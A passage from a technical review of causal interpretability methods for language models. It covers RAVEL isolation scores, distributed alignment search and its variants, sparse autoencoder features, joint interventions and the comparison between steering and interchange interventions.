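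Country remained entangled with language, and latitude with longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tended to change the other, even when the training loss penalised this. An average Iso score can hide this kind of failure. For the country block, MDAS had an average Iso score of 82.7% over five other attributes. If all the errors fell on language prompts, the swap would have made 87% of those answers wrong and left the other four attributes unaffected.

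*RAVEL* found the same difficult pairs with all five supervised methods: the adversarial probe, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS. Their training objectives differ, so the agreement suggests that the entanglement is in the network rather than an artefact of one method. But all five swap neurons or linear directions in the vector at one token, so they would all miss a separation that needed several tokens or a non-linear map.

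Country and language may also be entangled for a different reason than latitude and longitude. If the network computes a city's language from its country, the isolation loss trains the map towards the wrong answer. That explanation does not apply to latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other. The network might store the two coordinates in overlapping directions, or use the same later components to output both.

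The country results also depended on the layer. In the earliest layers, the blocks that MDAS found did not work for new cities, so Cause was low. By layer 8 Cause was fairly high, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso then rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. *RAVEL* concludes that the network gradually disentangles the attributes. The network may instead still be computing other attributes from the country at layer 8, in which case Iso would rise once it had finished, even if it never changed how it stored the attributes.

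### Sparse autoencoders with a trained selection

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder without any particular attribute in mind, so its features could isolate an attribute without being trained to. But researchers still have to choose which features to swap, and in recent tests they use training to make that choice.

*SAEBench* trains a binary mask that selects which feature values to copy from the source to the base. It covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on the isolation task. They learn nested sets of features, so that the small sets must also reconstruct the activation. They did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction quality, so those measures are a poor guide to how well the features separate attributes.

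*SAEBench* also notes that changing a few influential features can be enough to change the model's answer, even if the attribute is spread over many more. A high score therefore doesn't imply that the mask has found every feature that holds the attribute.

The test appears insensitive to some known faults of autoencoders. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty against feature splitting, where several features share one concept, and feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. The penalty reduced both faults in a standard type of autoencoder, but the score on *RAVEL* stayed about the same. A trained mask can select several split features together, which may be why splitting makes little difference to the score.

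### The benchmark on newer models

Mueller and colleagues run a smaller version of the city task on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with country, continent and language as the only attributes. Half of the source inputs are prompts that ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking a question. For the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached high accuracy in layers 18 and 19 with attribute prompts as sources, but its accuracy was generally lower with Wikipedia sentences. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia sources reduce false positives in which the source's answer happens to match the base's.

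They call their supervised method DAS, but they train it to match the causal model on both kinds of pairs, including those whose answer should stay the same. This makes it closer to MDAS than to the DAS of the 2024 experiments. The table gives IIA for Gemma-2 2B as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
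| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

DAS scores higher than full replacement by 27 points on continent, 8 on country and 17 on language, but full replacement is a weak baseline because a map that changes nothing would score at least 50. The masks score lower than DAS, and the mask over autoencoder features scores 1 to 4 points below the mask over plain neurons. Poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain that gap here, because Mueller and colleagues add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after each swap. They conclude that autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons for locating these variables.

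Country has the lowest average of the three attributes for DAS and each mask. Results on Llama-3.1 were similar, with DAS averaging 75% on continent, 58% on country and 63% on language.

Muratore and Mathis matched supervised alignment on this benchmark in 2026 without giving their method any correct answers. They list the possible answers for each attribute and take the target from the model. They still train for isolation, but the target is what the model would have output, whether or not it is correct. They use only linear maps because they consider success with a non-linear map weaker evidence.

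When a map's score is imperfect, *Bucketing the Good Apples* groups the inputs so that swaps within a group nearly always succeed, rather than looking for a map with a higher average. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Its experiments include a factual-recall task based on *RAVEL*, and MDAS is one of the methods it uses to find alignments. An average of 70% could mean that a map works moderately well for all cities, or that it works for some and fails for others, and this procedure can distinguish the two.

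### More powerful searches

Ordinary MDAS learns one fixed block for each attribute, and the researcher chooses which token to change. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selects both the block and the tokens with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output configures the intervention. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's internal states on both inputs. It selects which tokens to pair, then rotates or reflects a set of learned directions to obtain the block. The swap is still linear, and the block has 128 of the 4,096 coordinates.

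The results below are for Llama3-8B. In the symmetric version, the hypernetwork must select tokens the same way for the base and the source.

| Method | City Cause | City Iso | Average over five entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per entity type | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
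| Symmetric HyperDAS, one for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The best version improves on MDAS by almost 9 points. These scores are not comparable with those for Llama2-7B because the model is newer and the evaluation differs. Sun and colleagues test on new prompts, but their training data contain all 3,552 cities in the benchmark, so this is not a test on unseen entities. They also use only two of the four verb attributes.

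Sun and colleagues worry that a method this powerful might add information to the target model instead of revealing what is there. While developing it, they found a clear case of a related problem. For the base prompt "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source "I love Paris" and the instruction to locate latitude, the correct output is still "Austria". The hypernetwork had access to the model's internal states for the whole base prompt, so it could detect that the question was about a country and not a latitude. It learned not to intervene whenever the attribute in the question differed from the one in the instruction. This satisfies the isolation loss perfectly without separating latitude from country.

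To remove the shortcut, Sun and colleagues hid the mention of the attribute and every later token of the base prompt from the hypernetwork. Its intervention then could not depend on the question, as with a fixed block.

A second shortcut was to blend vectors from several tokens, which the soft choices used in training allowed. Versions trained with no penalty on multiple pairings, or with too strong a penalty, had Disentangle scores of about 94% on occupations when they could blend vectors, but did badly when each base token had to pair with a single source token. Sun and colleagues therefore tuned the penalty and allowed only one-to-one pairs in the final test.

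Some of the remaining behaviour is hard to interpret as locating a variable. With entities of three tokens, the asymmetric version usually read the attribute from the last token of the source entity but wrote it to the second-to-last token of the base entity. In late layers, it often intervened on punctuation in prompts formatted as data records, which was not previously known to store attributes. If a token holds the attribute, reading and writing should both work there. The symmetric version enforces this. It did well on cities, but its average over all five entity types was less than a point above MDAS. When one hypernetwork had to cover all the types, it mostly stopped changing the target.

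Sun and colleagues also compared the vectors that the hypernetwork uses to adjust its block for each attribute. The vectors for latitude and longitude were very similar, which fits the earlier finding that MDAS had difficulty separating these two attributes in an older model.

The strongest scores on the newer benchmark come from a 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on locating causal variables, submitting two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which squashes large values. The other does this too and adds a small feed-forward network. The results for Llama-3.1 are below, again averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

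| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| With tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| With tanh and feed-forward network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

Both entries improve on DAS by 8 to 12 points on average, but the feed-forward network adds nothing to the gain from tanh. Arad and colleagues report that this network is active only during training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier search for good directions rather than a more powerful final map. They still caution that a non-linear method can find variables that the model does not contain, and they ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

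### What an isolation score tests after training

When a map is trained to isolate, its Iso score is no longer independent evidence for the map. DAS trained on the cause loss alone isn't optimized to leave the other attributes unchanged, so its 51% Iso score on cities is an independent check on the block it found. MDAS is trained to find blocks that pass the Iso test. Its 90% score still shows that such a block exists for these attributes.

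Testing on held-out entities restores part of the check. MDAS had an Iso score of 89.8% on cities it had not seen, slightly higher than its 85.9% on familiar cities with new prompts, so memorised answers for particular cities cannot explain the result. There is no such evidence for HyperDAS, because its test cities were all in its training data. It would be especially useful for HyperDAS because a hypernetwork has much more capacity to memorise.

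Testing on new entities does not show whether a block carries attributes left out of training. That requires holding out attributes, but *RAVEL*, Mueller and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all train and test on the same ones. With the same data, a researcher could train a country block to leave continent and language unchanged, then check whether it also leaves latitude unchanged. The gap is serious because the largest blocks in the Llama2-7B experiments take up half the vector. Swapping one could also transfer a city's population, climate or football club, and a loss that covers only five other attributes would not penalise this.

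## Intervening on several variables at once

Isolation tests fill one block of coordinates at a time. An alignment map with blocks for several variables also predicts the effects of joint interventions, which fill two or more blocks together. These predictions can fail even if every intervention on one block works. A map has compositional consistency to the extent that the network's output under joint interventions matches the output the high-level causal model predicts.

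### One source for each variable

The definition comes from the DAS paper, in which Geiger and colleagues allow any number of sources. Let b be the base input and let s₁, …, s_k be the sources for the variables X₁, …, X_k. As in a single swap, the researcher records the activation vector for each input and applies the alignment map φ. The new vector takes each variable's block from that variable's own source and the remainder from the base:

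new activation = φ⁻¹[ remainder(b), block₁(s₁), …, block_k(s_k) ]

In the high-level causal model, the researcher runs b with each X_j fixed at the value it has on s_j.

A single swap is the case k = 1. A full IIA calculation averages over every choice of base and sources, so each extra variable multiplies the number of interventions by the number of possible inputs. The two-neuron "and" network has four possible inputs, which give 16 single swaps for each variable and 64 joint swaps of both. For a language model, researchers can only average over a sample of the possible interventions.

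### Hierarchical equality

The task from the first DAS experiment, (w = x) = (y = z), shows what a joint intervention adds. The output is true if the left and right equalities are both true or both false.

Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), so the left equality is true, the right equality is false and the output is false. The source input for the left equality is (D, E, F, F), where it is false, and the source input for the right equality is (G, G, H, H), where it is true. The causal model predicts the following.

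| Variables swapped | Left equality | Right equality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | false | false |
| Left | false | false | true |
| Right | true | true | true |
| Both | false | true | false |

Flipping either variable changes the output from false to true, but flipping both leaves it false. A map whose swaps only push the network away from its original answer, without changing anything that works like an equality, could therefore pass both single-swap tests. It would fail the joint test if the network answered "true" after both swaps. This possibility matters for the non-linear maps that researchers later tried on the same task.

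The joint swap is not enough by itself, because a map that changes nothing also leaves the output at false. Such a map passes the joint test in the last row but fails the single-variable tests in the two rows above it, so the single and joint scores have to be read together.

Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks that solved the task perfectly. The table shows IIA at the first layer, as a percentage, for a causal model with both equalities and for one with only the left equality. Chance is about 50%.

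| Neurons in the layer | Coordinates per variable | Both equalities | Left equality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88 | 85 |
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 85 |
| 16 | 8 | 100 | 90 |
| 32 | 2 | 93 | 92 |
| 32 | 4 | 97 | 94 |
| 32 | 16 | 99 | 99 |

These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to whole neurons gave at most 73% at this layer. The learned rotations reached at most 67% at the second layer and 53% at the third, probably because the network had by then begun to combine the two equalities into an answer.

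The column for both equalities pools single and joint interventions, which Geiger and colleagues mixed at random. A score of 100% therefore means that every joint intervention succeeded, but a lower score doesn't show how often the joint interventions failed. If half of the examples were joint and the single interventions always succeeded, a pooled score of 97% would mean a joint score of 94%, and a pooled score of 88% would mean a joint score of 76%.

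They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a layer that large contains enough random structure for the search to exploit. The networks in the table had only 16 or 32 neurons, so random structure is unlikely to explain their scores.

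### When the remainder matters

A joint test of two variables adds nothing to single-variable tests if the two variables' blocks fill the whole state. The new activation then consists of block 1 from s₁ and block 2 from s₂, with nothing left from the base. Taking s₂ as the base and swapping in block 1 from s₁ produces the same activation. If the predicted output depends only on these two variables, the prediction is also the same, so the joint intervention is equivalent to a single intervention with s₂ as the base.

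In the "and" network, for example, neuron 1 stands for the first argument and neuron 2 for the second. Swapping either neuron alone agrees with the causal model in 15 of 16 cases. Swapping both gives the wrong result only when neuron 1's value comes from [1,1] and neuron 2's from [0,1], regardless of the base input. This happens in 4 of the 64 joint swaps, so joint IIA is also 15/16.

The best hierarchical equality result probably has this limitation. Two blocks of 8 coordinates fill a layer of 16 neurons, so every joint swap in that setting would be equivalent to a single swap. The runs with two coordinates per variable left 12 of the 16 coordinates as a remainder and scored 97%.

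Geiger and colleagues' experiment with BERT is better evidence in this respect. Its causal model had the entailment variable and a second variable for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. At layer 9, IIA was 100% with 256 coordinates for each variable. The vector has 768 coordinates, so even a joint swap left a third of it at its base values, along with the vectors at all other tokens. Training again mixed single and joint swaps.

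With a remainder, a joint swap combines parts of three inputs, which no single swap can do. This matters if the remainder also carries information about the variables. Suppose a different network for "and" has a block y₁ that copies the first argument, a block y₂ that copies the second, and a remainder that still holds both arguments of the base, x₁ and x₂. Its later layers compute

total = y₁ + y₂ + 0.4(x₁ + x₂)

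and output "true" if the total exceeds 2.2. Every single swap works. If a swap makes both blocks 1, one of them already had that value in the base, so the remainder contributes at least 0.4 and the total is at least 2.4. If either block is 0, the total is at most 1.8.

If the base is [0,0] and both blocks are filled with 1 from two sources, the causal model predicts "true". But the remainder adds nothing and the total is only 2.0, so the network outputs "false". Single swaps score 100% and joint swaps score 94% over all combinations, but the network fails every joint swap that changes both arguments from false to true.

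In a language model, a swap usually changes one layer at one token, so there is nearly always a remainder. Joint tests of three or more variables can add information even when there is no remainder, because filling two of three blocks from different sources mixes three inputs even if the blocks take up the whole vector.

### How to read a lower joint score

Joint scores are usually lower than single ones, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose each of two blocks works in 95% of single swaps. If the errors were independent, both blocks would work in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of joint swaps. A joint score of 90% would therefore not be evidence that the blocks interfere with each other.

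The two blocks' errors may not be independent. If each block fails in 5% of cases and both fail on the same cases, the joint score can stay at 95%. If they never fail on the same case, one or the other fails in 10% of cases, and the joint score is 90%. A joint score well below 90% therefore requires another explanation, such as two swaps that each work alone but not together. The range is wider for weaker blocks. Two blocks that each work in 70% of cases could have a joint score anywhere from 40% to 70% without interfering with each other, and the score would be 49% if their errors were independent.

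The joint score for the neuron alignment of the "and" network is at the upper end. It is 94%, the same as each of the two single scores, because one combination of neuron values causes all the errors. If the errors were independent, the joint score would be 88%.

An average score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. With two-valued variables, a random source has the same value as the base about half the time, and then the swap should change nothing. If these easy cases always succeed, a score of 95% on single-variable swaps means that the block works in only 90% of the cases where its value changes. Only a quarter of joint swaps change both variables, and if the two blocks fail independently, both should work in 81% of those. A separate score for these swaps is much more informative than the overall average.

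Accuracy can also drop in a joint swap because one block fails on its own. In the BERT experiment with blocks of 256 coordinates, the two-variable hypothesis scored 67% at layer 7, while entailment alone scored 91%. The two blocks might interfere with each other, or the vector swapped at layer 7 might not yet encode the negation. Geiger and colleagues did not test a hypothesis with negation as its only variable, so the scores do not distinguish between these explanations. The cleanest comparison is to score single and joint swaps from the same trained map on the same bases and sources.

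### Two boundaries in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues learn the size of each block by giving every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 while they train Boundless DAS. The weight determines how much of the coordinate's value comes from the source. The weights are close to 1 inside a block and fall off smoothly at its edges. The edges gradually sharpen during training, and for evaluation they round the weights to 0 or 1.

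One hypothesis about Alpaca's price task had two variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", with the answer "yes" if both are true. Its best IIA was 86%, compared with 90% for the hypothesis with the lower bound alone.

Each example behind the 86% swapped one variable from one source, so it is not a joint score. Wu and colleagues read the slightly lower scores as a sign that aligning several variables at once is harder. Their interpretation concerns how hard it is to train one map for two variables, and it leaves open whether the two blocks work together.

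Their other checks also changed only one variable at a time. IIA for the two-boundary hypothesis was 83% both when they added irrelevant sentences to the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". This is good evidence that the single swaps do not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one reduced IIA from 83% to 53% at one of the best positions.

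A joint test could add information here because each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates, which left a large remainder. But the task would make the test fairly insensitive. The next table shows joint swaps that change both variables, and the answer each would give if only one of the two blocks worked.

| Price in the base input | Predicted answer | Only the lower-bound block works | Only the upper-bound block works |
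|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | no | yes | no |
| Inside the range | no | no | no |
| Above the range | no | no | yes |

Four of the six partial failures still give the predicted answer. In hierarchical equality, every partial failure gives the wrong answer, because changing either variable always changes the output. A researcher testing joint interventions should choose a task with this property, or at least bases and sources for which a partial failure would give the wrong answer.

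### The order of interventions

A joint intervention fills all the blocks at once, but a researcher could also fill them one after another. In a causal model the result is the same, because interventions that fix different variables commute, and when two interventions fix the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one.

Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves that in causal models without cycles, any finite sequence of interventions gives the same model as one combined intervention that keeps the last value assigned to each variable. Makhija also checks the proof in Lean.

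*Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues' account of the general theory, uses these laws to define well-behaved interventions. Any set of operations with the same structure is an intervention algebra, even if the operations do not literally fix variables. Setting individual digits of a number is an example. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 8 has the same effect as setting it only to 8. The digits therefore behave like separate variables, even if the computer stores only one number.

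Flipping a true-or-false value breaks the override law, because a second flip restores the original value and so does not have the same effect as one flip. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the laws as a kind of modularity, in which one intervention leaves the results of the others intact.

Swaps that use a single invertible alignment map always satisfy both laws, because the map gives every activation a unique list of coordinates and each swap overwrites only its own block of that list. This holds for any invertible map, including a random rotation, so satisfying the laws is not evidence that the blocks match variables the network uses. In the "and" network, swaps of the two neurons commute and override each other, but one of the sixteen single swaps gives the wrong output.

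### Subspaces learned separately

The laws can fail if a researcher learns a separate map for each variable. *RAVEL*'s loss covers one attribute at a time. The isolation part of the loss penalizes country swaps that change the answer about language, but minimizing the loss separately for country and language does not force the two blocks to be at right angles.

In a two-dimensional example of the problem, one variable has direction u = (1, 0) and the other has direction v = (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. To set the coordinate along u to 1, the researcher measures the current coordinate and moves the activation along u by the difference. The procedure for v is the same.

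If the activation starts at (0, 0), setting its coordinate along u to 1 moves it to (1, 0). Its coordinate along v is now 0.5, because the two directions overlap. Setting that coordinate to 1 moves the activation by 0.5 along v to (1.25, 0.43), which also raises the coordinate along u from 1 to 1.25. In the opposite order, the activation moves to (0.5, 0.87) and then to (1, 0.87), and the coordinate along v ends at 1.25 instead.

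| Procedure | Final activation | Coordinate along u | Coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set u, then v | (1.25, 0.43) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Set v, then u | (1, 0.87) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Compute both moves at the start and add them | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set both in one linear map | (1, 0.58) | 1 | 1 |

Adding the two moves together makes the result independent of their order, but neither coordinate gets its intended value. Steering vectors are fixed directions that researchers add to an activation to change a model's behaviour, and combining them carries a similar risk.

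The last row shows that the laws can hold despite the angle between u and v. A single invertible linear map can have the coordinates along u and v as its two blocks. Changing one coordinate then moves the activation in a direction that leaves the other unchanged. Setting u first gives (1, −0.58) and setting v first gives (0, 1.15), but both orders end at (1, 0.58). The laws fail in the first two rows because each variable has its own map, and the coordinates that map holds fixed do not include the other variable's coordinate.

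The size of the disturbance depends on the values set as well as the angle. If the researcher sets u to 1 and then v to −1, the coordinate along u falls to 0.25, so the second intervention undoes most of the first.

Large blocks are likely to overlap substantially. If two blocks of 512 coordinates were oriented at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector in one would have on average an eighth of its squared length in the other. For blocks of 2,048 coordinates, the average would be half. These block sizes worked best for most attributes when *RAVEL* applied DAS to Llama2-7B.

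When blocks are learned separately, the joint score may therefore be poor because the second swap altered what the first one wrote, which has little to do with how the network combines its variables. Researchers can check for this by applying the swaps in both orders, or by measuring the first block again after the second swap. They can avoid the problem by training one map with a separate block for each variable, as Geiger and colleagues did for hierarchical equality.

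### Which maps preserve an abstraction

Formal definitions from 2026 include joint interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* requires an interchange abstraction to give the right result for every collection of disjoint sets of variables, with a separate source for each set. For two variables, there are four kinds of intervention: two single swaps, a swap of both from one source, and a swap of both from two sources. For three variables there are 14 kinds, and for five there are 202, of which only five are single swaps. An experiment that reports only single swaps therefore tests a small part of the definition.

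The same work extends the definition to variables spread over many neurons. An invertible map first turns the network into an equivalent causal model with new coordinates, and the interchange condition then applies to blocks of those coordinates.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines how far a successful map can change without losing its meaning. It covers deterministic models in which the high-level causal model matches the network exactly, and allows interventions on any number of complete blocks. Its theorem says that every abstraction built on a given set of blocks survives an invertible change of coordinates inside a block, a reordering of coordinates if the researcher tracks where each block went, or a combination of the two. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

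A swap replaces a whole block, so changing the coordinates within the block does not affect the resulting activation. This holds if a researcher rotates the country block, or even applies an invertible non-linear function to it. Single and joint swaps of whole blocks therefore cannot determine the coordinates within a block.

Mixing two blocks is different because setting a variable may no longer mean writing a fixed value. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are separate variables, each either 0 or 1. Define new coordinates y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if its arguments differ and 0 if they are equal. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. Setting y₁ to 0 instead would make x₁ equal to x₂.

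The theorem guarantees that a mixed map breaks some abstraction, but not the one that the researcher is testing. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary coordinates in two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). The high-level variables are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Now replace x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃. This mixes the blocks, but the two copies of x₃ cancel in the variable for the first block:

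(x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂

A map that mixes the blocks can still leave each variable readable from its own block and give the right results under both single and joint interventions. A perfect score on every joint intervention therefore does not identify a unique set of blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues also tested the harmless changes on small autoencoders trained on synthetic data. They edited one block in a reference autoencoder and transferred the edit to four other independently trained autoencoders. The outputs stayed close to the correct ones, with normalized squared errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. They excluded six more autoencoders that reconstructed the data too poorly. Each edit changed only one of the two blocks, so they did not test joint interventions, although the theorem covers them.

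## Isolation and composition can come apart

If a country block holds only the country and a language block holds only the language, filling both should change both facts and nothing else. However, a map that passes isolation tests can still fail joint tests, and passing joint tests does not make isolation tests unnecessary. Two small made-up networks show why.

### A counterexample in each direction

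Suppose a network holds two facts about an entity, A and B, each coded as 0 or 1. The alignment map gives each fact a block, y_A and y_B, and the remainder contains a backup copy of each, r_A and r_B. When a prompt is about A, the later layers compute

answer = y_A − (y_A − r_A)(y_B − r_B)²

The formula for B is the same with the letters exchanged. Swapping A alone leaves y_B equal to r_B, so the second term is zero and the network outputs the source's value of A. Its answer about B does not change. Every swap of a single fact therefore passes both the cause and isolation tests. But when a joint swap changes both facts, the squared factor is 1 and the answer about A becomes y_A − (y_A − r_A), which is r_A. The network outputs the base's values for both facts, as it would without any intervention.

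In the reverse case, isolation fails but the joint intervention succeeds. This can happen when two blocks are learned separately, as in *RAVEL*'s methods. Suppose coordinate 1 holds a city's country and coordinate 2 its language, and the country block wrongly covers both coordinates while the language block covers only coordinate 2. Copying the country block from Tokyo into a run on Paris changes the answer to a language prompt to "Japanese", which is an isolation failure. But if the language block is then copied from Cairo, the network outputs "Japan" and "Arabic", as the causal model predicts. The outputs would be correct for any other pair of sources too, because the second swap overwrites the language value copied in the first. The joint test exposes the fault only when the blocks are copied in the opposite order.

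The blocks of a single alignment map cannot overlap, which makes a thorough joint test stricter. One of its cases uses the base as the source for language. This is the same as not intervening on language, so the joint test includes an isolation test for this pair of variables. In practice, researchers sample sources from hundreds or thousands of inputs, so they will rarely draw the base. A joint test of only country and language also cannot show whether intervening on the country block changed the time zone.

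### Selective features and non-interacting features

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same split in real language models. The study steered features, pushing an activation towards a concept instead of copying a value from a source input, and measured two properties. A feature is selective if steering it changes its own concept and little else. Two features do not interact if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the effects of steering each one alone.

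Suppose that steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3 and of a scientific topic by 2, and that steering another raises them by 1 and 3. Neither feature is selective, because each affects both sentiment and topic. But if steering both raises the log-odds by 4 and 5, the features do not interact, and we can predict the joint effect from the separate ones.

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar so that they would know every concept in the text. The grammar labels each sentence for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In some versions of the training data, they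 made two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often than they would by chance. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with linear probes as a supervised comparison.

The features looked well separated on correlation-based scores. One such score takes the feature that correlates best with each concept value and averages those correlations. Probes scored highest on it until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The highest-scoring autoencoders were Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of features active, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences.

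A second set of scores suggests that the autoencoders trailed the probes because each concept was spread over many features. Most features predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly, but their accuracy generally levelled off only once they could use about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and any failures to come from single features too weak to move their target.

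### What a steered feature changed

For each concept value, they took the best-correlated feature, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and ran the rest of the model. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so that poor reconstruction could not cause the changes. A probe on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Selectivity compares the target with everything else that the same feature moved:

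selectivity of feature i = |change in concept i| / Σ |change in concept j|

The sum runs over the values of the other concepts, so if i is "news", it excludes the other three domains. A second score, independence, has the same numerator but divides it by the changes in concept i that result from steering the other concepts' features. Both scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as much as all the unrelated values combined.

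The table gives the average, with the best single concept or feature in parentheses.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
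| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The denominator is a sum over unrelated values, so these figures depend on how many there are. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each target has between seven and nine unrelated ones. A feature that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.25, an average unrelated value moves about half as much as the target, and at 0.84 it moves about 15% as much. The features therefore favoured their targets, but most also moved several other concepts.

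Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause, because average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. The choice of features does not explain it either. The features that best detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the final probe. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly.

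To test for interactions, they steered the target's feature and an unrelated one separately, added the two changes in the target's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both in one run. They did this at five strengths, with science and positive sentiment as the targets. The R² between the summed and actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and correlation level.

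That is less surprising than it looks, because the sparse shift autoencoders work on the final layer and a linear probe reads the result with no layers in between, so their effects add up almost by construction. The strengths also covered a fifty-fold range, so most of the variation in the data comes from strength, and R² could stay high despite a moderate interaction. The ReLU and Top-K results are more informative because those autoencoders are in the middle of the network, and the remaining layers could have made the two effects interact.

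Mueller and colleagues conclude that finding two features in separate subspaces does not establish that they control separate concepts. To establish that, researchers have to change each feature and check all the concepts in the output.

A joint-intervention test should also sometimes find an interaction. In the hierarchical equality task, flipping both intermediate variables leaves the output unchanged. If each flip alone raises the log-odds of "true" from −3 to 3, adding the effects gives 9 for both flips together, but under the causal model the value should be negative. Effects should add only when each variable has its own output, as with separate questions about a city's country and language.

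### Adding a vector and copying a value

In its usual form, steering adds the same vector v to every activation h, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h → h + αv

A swap with a rotation as its alignment map is also an addition, but the added vector depends on both inputs:

h → h + P(h_source − h)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the variable's block, so the swap adds nothing if the two inputs agree on that block. Repeating the steering doubles its effect, so steering violates the override law that swaps satisfy. The length of the vector a swap adds is limited by the distance between two real activations, while a researcher can make the steering coefficient α as large as needed.

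In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two operations directly. They gave Qwen ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task, and tried to restore the right behaviour by intervening at the prompt's last token. One method copied the vector from the unshuffled prompt at a single layer. Another added a standard steering vector for the task at that layer. The table gives each method's gain in preference for the right answer, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying the vector at that layer and every later one.

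| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the vector from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length scored between 0.61 and 0.67, more than the task's own vector, so the effect was not specific to the task. A random direction scored 0.18. In Llama, no comparison direction scored above 0.09.

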